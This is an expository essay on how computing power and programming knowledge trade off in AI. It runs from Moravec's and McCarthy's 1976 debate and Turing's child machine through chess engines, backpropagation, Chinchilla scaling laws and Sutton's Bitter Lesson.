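Moravec compared the brain with the PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, in two ways, one of which used vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, the eye handles about ten images a second, and he judged the visual cortex deep enough to apply a thousand simple operations, such as finding edges, to each image. By this estimate, human vision performs about 10,000 operations a second on a million-point image. A carefully written PDP-10 program took 160 seconds for one such operation, so the computer was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. Moravec reduced this to 100,000 because a computer might not need to apply every operation to every part of the picture.

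Moravec's other comparison used a general measure of computing. He counted a machine's change to one of N equally likely states as log₂ N bits. When N counts every state the machine could ever reach, log₂ N is its "total potential variety", which for a computer without external devices equals Turing's measure of storage capacity. The PDP-10's was 9.4 million bits, close to the 10^7 that Turing had thought practicable in 1950. To include speed, Moravec divided log₂ N by the time *t* each change takes, giving computing power in bits per second.

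In a microsecond, the PDP-10 could carry out any of 2^5 instructions on any of 2^4 registers and 2^18 memory locations. That makes 2^27 possible next states, or 27 million bits per second. Because many instructions give the same result in a different order, Moravec cut the figure to 8.5 million. He assumed the brain had 40 billion nerve cells, each able to switch between firing and not firing once a millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. That is 4.7 million times the PDP-10's figure, a ratio he described as about a million.

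Like Turing's storage capacity, this measures the range of things that hardware could do, useful or not. Moravec also deducted for redundant instructions in the computer but not for redundant patterns of firing in the brain. The vision estimate was similar in size, which is somewhat reassuring, but both calculations assume that the brain uses its cells efficiently.

Moravec also noticed that programmers were already giving up computing power to save their own time. A PDP-10 provided at most about 10^7 bits per second, and each person sharing it got about a tenth of that. Writing in a convenient language instead of the machine's own code reduced that by another factor of ten, and running the program through an interpreter could leave only 10^4 bits per second. Programmers accepted the loss because efficient code takes longer to write. Rewiring the machine's components for each task could instead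 raise its potential power to about 10^12 bits per second, but would take far more design work.

### Cheap processors and flying shingles

The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected microprocessors to cut it a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. A thousand dollars already bought a small machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them in 1976 and the equivalent of a million in 1986. Much of the essay describes a network for connecting so many processors and ways to program them, though he admitted that the software was "only partly baked". Even his hardware forecast was too optimistic. By the rates he later published, computing per dollar grew only about sixtyfold in those ten years, rather than a thousandfold.

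Moravec compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but it was very hard without enough power for the weight. With enough power, he wrote, even a shingle will fly. Engineers refined the shape of wings only after they had bad aeroplanes to experiment with, whereas AI researchers were trying to design the perfect aeroplane from first principles. Because their machines were weak, they had to look for methods that needed little computation, "even where there is no evidence that they exist". On stronger machines they could have tried several wasteful methods, compared the results and improved the best one. Moravec also accused the field's leaders of snobbery for wanting to discover laws of intelligence, as if AI were theoretical physics.

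The history of flight supports him less than he suggested. Samuel Langley's full-sized aircraft of 1903 had a much more powerful engine than the Wright brothers', but it crashed into the Potomac nine days before they flew. The Wrights had learned to control an aircraft by experimenting with gliders, which had no engine.

### McCarthy's comments

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) shared Moravec's general optimism but doubted his conclusions. Moravec had written that most AI problems had known brute-force solutions, which existing machines were too weak to run. McCarthy called this "simply false". He saw no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times what Moravec asked for. He also thought existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence,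 and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough.

McCarthy then used Moravec's own figures to argue against him. If one operation on a million-point image takes 160 seconds, a thousand operations take 160,000 seconds, or less than two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and the newer KL-10 would do the job in about nine hours. If computers lacked only speed, Moravec should therefore have been able to demonstrate the brute-force solution on a single picture, however slowly.

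This is a strong objection, because a slow computer with the right program still gets the right answer. Moravec could have replied that finding the right program takes many attempts. At nearly two days per picture, a hundred attempts would take six months. But he would then be describing speed as a limit on research, and conceding that nobody yet had the program.

Moravec kept the sentence about brute-force solutions in the 1978 version of *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. But he stated the hardware gap more narrowly there, saying computers were 100,000 to a million times too slow at things "for which humans are specially wired", such as seeing and hearing. This is compatible with McCarthy's view that existing machines were fast enough for other kinds of thinking.

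McCarthy granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase in computing power. This is consistent with his belief that existing computers were sufficient. If, for example, people needed a century to find a program efficient enough for a PDP-10, but only twenty years to find an inefficient one for a machine a million times faster, they would reach AI sooner with the faster machine, even though it wasn't strictly necessary.

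### Searching for a program blindly

Chess has a brute-force solution, which Newman described in 1952. The rules prevent a game from lasting forever, so a program could follow every possible line of play to its end and work backwards. A position is won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. All other positions are draws. But with 35 legal moves at each turn and 40 moves by each player, there are more than 10^123 possible games. Shannon made a similar calculation in a 1950 paper on chess programming and concluded that computers would have to play some other way.

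In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin published a brute-force method for any problem whose solutions a computer can check. It tries every possible program but gives more time to the shorter ones:

1. In round *k*, the computer runs each program of length *L* (up to *k* bits) for 2^(*k* − *L*) steps and checks whatever the program prints.
2. If no program is the beginning of another, a round takes at most 2^*k* steps in total.
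3. If some program of *L* bits produces a solution and checks it in *T* steps, the computer will give it enough time by about round *L* + log₂ *T*.
4. Each round costs up to twice as much as the one before, so the whole search takes at most about 4 × 2^*L* × *T* steps.

The person running this search needs to know how to recognise a solution, but not how to solve the problem. However, the search can take about 2^*L* times as long as running the right program, where *L* is the program's length in bits. For a 20-bit program, that factor is about a million, which a modern computer can manage if the program runs quickly.

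A 1,000-bit program is about a day's work at Turing's rate of programming, and for a program of that length the factor is 2^1000, or about 10^301. A computer performing 10^18 operations a second for ten billion years would complete about 3 × 10^35 operations, enough to guarantee finding only programs shorter than 120 bits. Making the computer a thousand times faster would raise that limit by ten bits.

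Each bit of the program that is already known halves the number of versions to try, so knowing one bit helps as much as doubling the computing power. A programmer who could supply 960 of the 1,000 bits would leave 2^40 versions, or about a trillion, which is feasible if each runs quickly. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the day's programming that produces all 1,000 bits is equivalent to 1,500 years of hardware progress.

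A better search method can greatly reduce the computing power needed to replace programming skill. Levin's search checks only whether a program has succeeded. If a test also showed how many of the program's 1,000 bits were correct, the computer could change one bit at a time, keep each change that raised the score, and finish after about 1,000 tests. Ordinary programs provide no such score, because a single wrong bit can stop them from working at all. A neural network is easier to improve step by step, because a small change to a parameter usually changes the error only slightly.

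Conversation is also a problem because nobody knows how to check it automatically. If a person had to question each candidate program for five minutes, trying every setting of just twenty unknown bits would take ten years without a break. Moravec could point to brute-force procedures for chess and other checkable problems, but McCarthy was right that most AI problems had no usable brute-force solution, even on a machine a billion times faster.

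### Chess as a measured case

For a practical program, Shannon proposed looking only a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions, mainly by counting the pieces. The score replaces part of the search. With a perfect scoring rule, a program would need to look only one move ahead. If it searched to the end of every game instead, it would only have to score wins, draws and losses. All practical chess programs fall between these extremes.

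Programmers also learned to search less without changing the result. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level and is now considering another. If it sees that the opponent could answer the second move by winning its queen for nothing, it can reject that move without examining the other replies. Looking six turns ahead with 35 moves at each turn gives 1.8 billion final positions. In the best case, when the program examines the strongest moves first, alpha-beta pruning, as this method is called, reduces the number to about 86,000. Without it, a machine would have to be about 21,000 times faster to complete the same search in the same time.

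Faster hardware helped too. Moravec noted in his 1978 version that a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open in March 1977 on a computer about 20 times as fast as those previously used for chess. According to *Chess*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, the line of machines that led to Deep Blue examined 50,000 positions a second in 1985 and 200 million in 1997, so their speed doubled about once a year. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 under standard tournament time controls, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*.

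An earlier version, which searched 100 million positions a second, had lost to Kasparov in 1996. Between the matches, IBM's team doubled the speed and also improved the scoring of positions, so the extra speed may not fully explain the win. Deep Blue used special-purpose chips, a library of openings and scoring rules tuned with help from grandmasters, so even this famous example of brute force contained a lot of chess knowledge.

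A cleaner test is to give a later program less computing power. Hippke did this with the chess program Stockfish 8 in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) and *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). The table combines those results with Deep Blue's.

| Program | Hardware | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | IBM supercomputer, 1997 | Beat Kasparov |
| Stockfish 8 | Equivalent of a 1994 PC | About Kasparov's level |
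| Stockfish 8 | Equivalent of a 1997 PC | About 3,000 rating points |
| Stockfish 8 | Modern tournament conditions | 3,400 rating points |

If Stockfish had existed in 1997, nobody would have needed a supercomputer to beat the world chess champion. Hippke estimated that better algorithms were worth about ten years of hardware progress in chess, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. But Stockfish's developers refined it by playing huge numbers of test games on much faster machines, so programmers may not have been able to write it in 1994. Hippke also found that chess programs based on neural networks lost more strength on slow hardware than conventional ones did, so the best program can depend on the machine.

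Running an old program on a new machine tests whether computing power can make up for weaker programming. Rating lists rarely include this combination. The list Hippke consulted for *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) had Stockfish 14 at 3,745 points on a fairly recent processor, but it had the 1997 program Fritz 5.32 only on old hardware. The difference between their ratings therefore combines the effects of better software and faster machines.

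Matches between copies of the same program avoid this problem. In one series with the program Houdini 3, doubling the number of positions searched per move from 8,000 to 16,000 added 237 rating points, but doubling it from about two million to four million added only 79. Extra hardware still made the program stronger, but each doubling helped less.

### The curve of equal performance

A graph can show these trade-offs, with computing power on the horizontal axis and programming knowledge on the vertical axis. The combinations just good enough to beat Kasparov would form a curve that slopes down to the right. Deep Blue would be well to the right, while Stockfish on a 1994 PC would be higher up and further left. Economists draw similar curves for the amounts of labour and machinery that produce the same output.

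No program can make up for a machine with too little storage to hold it. Computing power can't entirely replace knowledge either, because even exhaustive search needs the rules of chess and a definition of winning, and Levin's search needs a way to check solutions. The amount of computation that additional knowledge saves can vary enormously. When people know very little about a problem, a small piece of knowledge can save more computation than any machine could ever perform.

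Researchers can measure how much computing power a program needs, but they have no agreed unit for knowledge and no data for a task that no program has yet performed. McCarthy and Moravec therefore could not measure the trade-off between computing power and knowledge that they disagreed about in 1976. McCarthy believed that the computers they already had were powerful enough for human-level intelligence, given enough knowledge of how to program them. He doubted that even a billion times more computing power would be enough with the knowledge of the time. Moravec thought that a million times more would bring researchers close enough to find the rest by experiment.

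### Forecasts from brain-sized hardware

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec forecast human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the brain's speed. Supercomputers reached that speed by then, but AI did not reach human level. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, explains what was wrong with the forecast in a series of imaginary conversations. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.)

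Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec graphed only the available computing power. As knowledge grows, the amount of hardware required falls, and AGI becomes possible when this falling line meets the rising line of available hardware. The brain indicates how much computing power evolution needed with its own methods, but it does not show where the two lines will meet.

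Yudkowsky compares this to forecasting AGI from electricity use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He is confident that a good enough program would need less computation than the brain, partly because computer chips can perform long sequences of steps far faster than nerve cells. He imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. This is close to McCarthy's position, though Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know when anyone could write the textbook.

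His main target was a 2020 report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how large a neural network would have to be to match the brain, how much computation it would take to train, and when someone could afford the training. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) reports that she estimated a 10 per cent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

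Cotra allowed for better programs by assuming that the computation needed would halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky objected that hardware can replace knowledge far less easily than this assumes. At that rate, someone using 2006 methods should have been able to match any neural network of 2021 with about 50 times as much computing power. But researchers in 2006 did not know how to train networks with many layers, and had no standard way to turn much more computation into better results. A winning 2007 entry for Netflix's prize for predicting film ratings, for example, averaged the answers of 107 models.

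Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered that Cotra's estimate works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction of exactly when transformative AI will arrive. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), he quotes Cotra's argument that once people can afford one route to transformative AI, somebody will probably take that route or a cheaper one. New ideas would then only bring the date forward. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he writes that he finds the method useful even though he accepts most of the weaknesses critics have pointed out.

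An upper limit of this kind is valid only if the computation-heavy approach works. Yudkowsky thought it probably would not. He suspected that a brain-sized version of the language models of the time would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something fairly similar to those models would probably succeed, given enough computation and decades of further improvements. Moravec and McCarthy had much the same disagreement in 1976, when Moravec thought known methods would work on bigger machines and McCarthy saw no guarantee of it.

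So far the evidence favours Karnofsky on whether the method keeps improving. Language models have gone well beyond GPT-4, but developers have also changed the training and now let models compute for longer before they answer, so nobody has tested the method unchanged. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander finds that Cotra was roughly right about spending and the price of computation, and that no change of method as drastic as Yudkowsky seemed to predict has happened yet. Cotra's largest error was to assume that better algorithms would make computation about 30 per cent more productive each year, whereas Alexander uses a later estimate of 200 per cent. Yudkowsky was therefore right that the amount of hardware required was the hard part to forecast, although progress since 2020 has been smoother than he expected.

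The AI researcher Samuel Albanie also defends Moravec in *Reflections on 2025* (2025). Albanie describes spending months on carefully designed computer-vision systems, which a simpler system trained with far more computation beat in early 2021. He calls the lesson the "Compute Theory of Everything" and traces it to Moravec's 1976 essay. The computer scientist Richard Sutton had drawn a similar lesson, which he called the Bitter Lesson. Bill Benzon, who reprinted part of Albanie's essay in *The compute theory of everything* (2026), replied that enough computation is necessary but not sufficient, because language models have a limited design.

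Albanie's story does not show that hardware can replace programming altogether. The simple system that beat his system was also a program, and its designers had to find a method that kept improving with more computation. But they no longer had to work out for themselves how to recognise what was in a picture.

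## Learning as a substitute for writing the program

The designers who beat Albanie left the details of recognising pictures to a training process. Turing had suggested doing much the same for all of adult human ability when he proposed the child machine.

### Turing's child machine

Turing thought an adult mind was the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. Programmers would have to supply only the state at birth. He presumed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he hoped there was so little mechanism that people could easily program something similar. As a first approximation, he assumed that educating the machine would take as much work as educating a child. A twenty-year education by one full-time teacher would take 20 person-years, whereas Turing estimated that writing everything by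 hand would take 3,000.

Turing added that mechanism and writing were, for his purposes, "almost synonymous". A computer keeps its program in the same store as its data, so a rule a teacher adds later can control the machine just as well as one a programmer put there at the start. The blank sheets are therefore unused storage, and education fills them with more program. The finished machine may need as much storage as one that sixty people programmed by hand, but nobody has to write out its contents.

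Biology partly supports the notebook comparison. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec noted that an insect's genome, at a few hundred million bits, is large enough to specify every connection among its roughly hundred thousand nerve cells. The human genome has only a few billion bits for about 100 billion nerve cells, so he concluded that the brain starts out as largely regular structures that learning then shapes. At his estimate of one byte per synapse, the brain holds about 8 × 10^14 bits, of which the genes could specify roughly one part in 100,000. A few billion bits is still more than the 10^9 that Turing allowed for his whole machine. But much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, so the child's mechanism could be far smaller than the genome, though it might still be hard to program.

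Turing didn't expect the first child machine to be a good one. An experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. He compared this to evolution and hoped it would be quicker, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change that would fix it. He left open whether the child machine should be as simple as possible or start with a complete system of logical inference and a store full of propositions such as "Everything that teacher says is true".

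Turing had taught one such machine a few things with rewards, which made it more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments, which made it less likely. He saw that this method conveys very little, because each reward or punishment gives the pupil at most one bit of information. He imagined a child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. The poem has forty lines of about 30 characters each. At 4.75 bits a character (log₂ 27, for 26 letters and a space), the child would need some 5,700 yes-or-no answers, or fewer if the child knew English and could guess some of the words. Filling a store of 10^9 bits at one reward or punishment a second would take 32 years without a break.

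He concluded that a teacher also needs "unemotional" channels of communication, such as a symbolic language for giving orders.

### Unorganised machines

Turing had already designed some trainable machines, which he called unorganised machines, in an unpublished 1948 report. The simplest, the A-type, was a network of units wired at random, each with two inputs. At every tick of a clock, a unit switched to 0 if both inputs had been 1, and to 1 otherwise. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996) examine the report in detail in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*.

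In a B-type machine, every connection also passed through a small switching device. In one setting the device reversed the signal, and in the other it always sent a 1, which made the receiving unit ignore that connection. A trainer could therefore organise a random network by setting the switches, without changing the wiring.

Turing claimed that a B-type machine with enough units could do any job, and could even become a universal computer. Copeland and Proudfoot point out that this is false of the machine as he defined it, since it cannot compute some simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. Putting two switching devices on each connection fixes this. A more serious problem was that Turing had no procedure for finding the right settings. A network with 1,000 switches has 2^1000 possible settings, the same as the number of 1,000-bit programs, so blind search is equally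 hopeless for both.

The child machine Turing had experimented with was the P-type, which had a training procedure. It began with an incomplete table of instructions. Whenever it reached a blank entry, it filled the entry in at random and marked it as tentative. A reward made all the tentative entries permanent, and a punishment erased them.

Suppose the table has twenty blanks, with two possible entries for each and only one of them right. If a trainer can judge each entry as the machine makes it, training will take about 40 guesses, but if the trainer can judge only the completed table, it will take about a million attempts on average. Training time can therefore depend much more on how closely the feedback follows each choice than on the speed of the machine.

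Turing wanted to program a network and a "teaching policy" into a computer, leave it running, and check on it later, like a school inspector. When he wrote this, the only electronic stored-program computer in existence was a tiny pilot version of the Manchester machine, so he worked through his examples on paper. By the time he had a larger computer, he had become more interested in biological growth. Two researchers at MIT, Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark, ran the first computer simulation of a small neural network in 1954, the year Turing died. They and the other pioneers seem not to have known of Turing's work. A shortage of hardware delayed his experiments at first, but his reluctance to publish probably did more to keep others from trying them.

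### How training fills the store

Turing's trainer needed a way to find out, for every setting in the network, which way to change it. A neural network makes this possible because its parameters can change by small amounts, whereas a switch is either on or off. To train a language model, a computer repeats four steps:

1. **Prediction.** The network takes in a passage of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
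2. **Error.** The training program looks up the token that actually came next and calculates the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave that token. A probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69.
3. **Gradient.** The program works out how fast the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient.
4. **Update.** The program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes on to more text.

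The difficult part is computing the gradient, which is the set of rates at which the error changes with each parameter. The program could estimate these rates by changing one parameter at a time and repeating the prediction, but a network with a billion parameters would need a billion extra predictions for a single update. Backpropagation, the standard method, computes all the rates in one pass by working backwards from the error.

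For example, a network with two parameters might multiply an input of 1 by 0.5, then multiply the result by 0.8 to give an output of 0.4. If the right answer is 1 and the error is half the squared difference, the error is 0.18. As the output rises, the error initially changes at a rate of −0.6. The second parameter multiplies a value of 0.5, so the error changes with that parameter at a rate of −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3. The first parameter affects the output only through the second, so its rate is −0.6 × 0.8 × 1 = −0.48. The program calculates the −0.6 once and uses it for both. In a larger network, it uses the results for each layer to calculate those for the layer before. Moving each parameter by a tenth of its rate, in the direction that reduces the error, gives 0.548 and 0.83. The output rises to about 0.455, and the error falls to 0.149.

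Training takes about six floating-point operations per parameter for each token, three times as many as running the network. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly C = 6ND operations. For a million parameters and 20 million tokens, this comes to 1.2 × 10^14 operations, which a computer performing 10^12 a second would finish in two minutes. If each parameter has 16 bits, a blind search over the same network would have 2^16,000,000 settings to try.

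The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of training, because a complete blind search would find the best setting, while training only improves on its starting setting and may stop well short of the best. Training also needs a right answer to compare with each prediction. Ordinary text supplies one at every token without anybody having to label it, so it serves as a very fast unemotional channel. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each right answer carries up to 17 bits, while one of Turing's rewards carries at most one.

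Training leaves a program in the machine's store, in the sense of Turing's remark about mechanism and writing, because what is stored determines what the machine does. Turing expected that a teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil, and this is true of people who train neural networks. Moravec discussed how easily an educated machine could be copied, which Turing did not, and noted that customers received speech-recognition programs that developers had already spent months or years training. Developers can therefore spread the cost of one education over any number of machines, which makes it worthwhile to spend far more on it than on a child's.

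### Why the method waited until 2012

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known in 1986. Neural networks took over computer vision only after 2012, when AlexNet, a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, won a contest to identify what was in photographs. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) credits the AlexNet paper with helping to start the deep learning revolution. Between 1986 and 2012, processors became much faster, and researchers collected much larger sets of examples and found better ways to train networks with many layers.

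Speed made a large difference. A training run that takes a week would take nearly 200 years on a machine 10,000 times slower. By Moravec's rates, a dollar bought about 6,500 times as much computing in 2000 as in 1986. AlexNet's designers also used graphics processors, chips that were made for video games and do many multiplications at once.

Moravec had seen this happen on a smaller scale. In the late 1980s, when widely available computers reached 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters and learned very little. After computers passed 100 MIPS, some programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything that way. People also wrote robot programs by hand when the programs were a few hundred thousand bytes long, but by the time they reached tens of millions of bytes, most of their content came from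 examples.

Faster processors would have achieved little without large sets of examples. A large network with only a few thousand pictures to learn from can memorise them all and still fail on new ones. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, an unusually large collection of photographs that people had labelled by hand. Speech recognition had needed a similar effort. The developers of Sphinx II, a 1992 program from Carnegie Mellon University, attracted thousands of volunteers with pizza and ice cream and trained the program on hundreds of hours of their speech.

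The clearest improvement in methods is in the gradient. Units in older networks usually passed their totals through an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than a quarter. Backpropagation multiplies by this slope at every layer, so after ten layers it shrinks the correction by a factor of about a million (0.25^10), before allowing for the effect of the parameters, and the first layers hardly learn. AlexNet's units instead replaced negative totals with zero and left positive ones unchanged, which gives a slope of 1 wherever the total is positive.

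That change takes only a line or two of code and no extra computation, so a lack of ideas also contributed to the delay. Researchers could have made it in 1986, but a network of AlexNet's size would still have been far beyond their computers. Because they could test such ideas only on small networks, they were also less likely to discover which ideas mattered for large networks. Hardware therefore looks like the most important of the three explanations, though we can't test this by rerunning history without one of them. For much of this period, the field had the reverse of a hardware overhang, because it had a method that needed faster machines and more data than anyone had.

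### What more computation buys

Once the method worked, researchers could measure how much more hardware improved it. In 2020, a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as its parameters, data and training computation increase, while the network's width and depth make little difference. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the pattern was influential because it held over many orders of magnitude, so developers could predict a large model's performance from smaller ones.

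Kaplan's team also concluded that developers with more computation should increase the size of the model much faster than the amount of data. A 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate. To demonstrate this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It outperformed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that was trained with the same amount of computation but on a quarter of the data. Gopher's developers had enough hardware to train a better model but did not know how best to use it.

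Hoffmann's team summarised their results in a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the average loss per token. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data.

The team's published values for this formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of about 240 training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding the exponents had made matters worse. The original values implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The corrected formula agrees with Chinchilla's 20:

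L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, N is 7 × 10^10 and D is 1.4 × 10^12. The second term is 0.082 and the third is 0.075, which gives a loss of 1.974. The training computation, 6ND, is 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The table compares this division of computation between parameters and data with three others.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training computation (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
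| 280 billion (like Gopher) | 0.35 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.992 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.886 |
| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.909 |

With a hundred times Chinchilla's computation, divided evenly between parameters and data, a model would have 700 billion parameters, and the avoidable part of the loss would fall from 0.157 to 0.069. Using all the computation for parameters would achieve less, because even a network of unlimited size trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a predicted loss of 1.892, slightly higher than the 700-billion-parameter model's.

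A fixed amount of computation is best divided between parameters and data when aA/N^a equals bB/D^b. At that point, a 1 per cent increase in parameters reduces the loss by as much as a 1 per cent increase in data. For Chinchilla, the two expressions equal 0.0284 and 0.0275, so its division is very close to the best one.

*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the Chinchilla approach as still widely used, but other recent work has found faults in its formula. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that a small neural network fits Chinchilla's own data better than the formula does. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) traced the formula's largest errors to models with far too much or too little data for their size, like the one in the last row of the table. The formula treats the benefits of parameters and data as independent, but *Skaling* found that increasing both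 helps more than the two separate gains combined.

Videau and colleagues' correction raises the sum of the second and third terms to a further power. On their own 134 training runs, it cut the average error in predicting much larger models from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent, but on another team's runs only from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent. At the scale of the largest current models, the best ratio of tokens to parameters can differ by a factor of a hundred between the two formulas. The worked example therefore gives a reasonable idea of how slowly the loss falls, but its third decimal place is unreliable.

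The formula also covers only the compute used for training. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) cites work showing that when many people will use a model, training a smaller one for longer than Chinchilla's ratio recommends can reduce the total compute needed to train and run it.

Developers have since found two other uses for computation, neither of which appears in the formula. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the steps that led to right answers more likely. This resembles Turing's rewards and punishments, and one verdict per attempt still carries at most one bit. Reinforcement learning works on language models because training on text has already filled most of the store. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will receive about ten rewards in a thousand attempts, while an untrained network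 producing random tokens would almost never receive one.

The other use is to let the model write out its working before it answers. For a model the size of LLaMa-3.1-405B, 10,000 tokens of working take about 8 × 10^15 operations, ten thousand times as many as a one-token answer. The model can try an approach, detect that it has failed and start again. Extra computation can therefore make up for missing knowledge, as search does in chess.

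By 2025, models that combined these methods had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used this result to challenge Sutton in the interview *Richard Sutton*. The result is good evidence that the methods work for problems whose answers someone can check. It is weaker evidence that they work for conversation, because there is no answer key for checking a reply.

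### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives the best-known argument for relying on computation. Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation have always been the most effective in the long run, "by a large margin". In his account, researchers keep building their own knowledge into their systems because it helps at first and is satisfying. But progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from someone who uses search or learning on a larger scale. He attributed this to the falling cost of computation, which most researchers ignore because it changes little during a single project.

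Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech-recognition competition of the 1970s, programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complex for people to write down, and that researchers should build in only the methods a machine needs to discover them for itself. Cyc's history fits this conclusion well, although he did not mention it.

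A week later the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*, replied that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere. Networks for labelling images succeed partly because their designers build in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. Making a network learn this from examples would, he thought, multiply the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. One network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign, which he blamed on designers not building in the way people allow for lighting when they judge colours. People know that stop signs are red, and collecting enough labelled pictures to teach the network this would, in his view, be just another way of building in human knowledge.

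Rodney Brooks was right that somebody has to design the network, choose what it should predict, collect the examples and decide when an answer deserves a reward. But this is less work than Lenat's team did on Cyc. They had to write another rule for each new area of knowledge, whereas the same training program can learn about tigers, coke and police from one collection of text. Brooks's claim that most learning problems need their own specially designed networks has also weakened since 2019. Language models of one general design now handle a wide range of tasks, and Kaplan's team found that the network's proportions hardly mattered.

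He has a stronger case about data. People wrote the text that language models learn from, so the models contain an enormous amount of human knowledge, even though nobody had to put it into a formal language. By 2025 Sutton himself had doubts on this point, telling Patel that language models use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

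Sutton mainly objected that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen as a result. He argued that it has no goal in the outside world, so it can't learn from its ordinary training whether it said the right thing. Patel answered that imitating people is a useful starting point because it lets a model get some answers right and then learn from experience. Sutton replied that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and added more general methods later, but in practice they had become attached to that knowledge and lost to people who had not become attached to it.

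Turing's arithmetic about rewards supports Patel, because a machine that starts with nothing and learns only from rewards gets very little information, and imitation supplies far more. But Sutton's proposed machine would also predict what it was about to see or feel and learn from its mistakes, which could supply as much information as text does. So far the most capable systems have used Patel's approach, but that does not rule out Sutton's.

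Learning has therefore removed the need to write most of the program by hand. It has also removed much of the difficulty caused by ignorance, because people no longer need to know how they recognise a face or work out who "they" refers to in a sentence. They still need a way to tell good performance from bad, and a design that can learn the task with the hardware and examples available. These are still programming difficulties in the old sense, and the change from S-shaped curves to simpler units suggests that the lack of a small idea can still prevent people from making good use of a great deal of hardware.

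### Data as the machine's education

Turing underestimated how much education the machine would need. A person who listened to speech at 150 words a minute, sixteen hours a day, would hear about a billion words in twenty years. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly a thousand times as many. The comparison isn't exact, because children also learn from what they see and touch. Rodney Brooks made a similar point about pictures, noting that a person may need only a handful of examples to learn something that a network needs millions to learn. He took this as a sign that the method was missing something.

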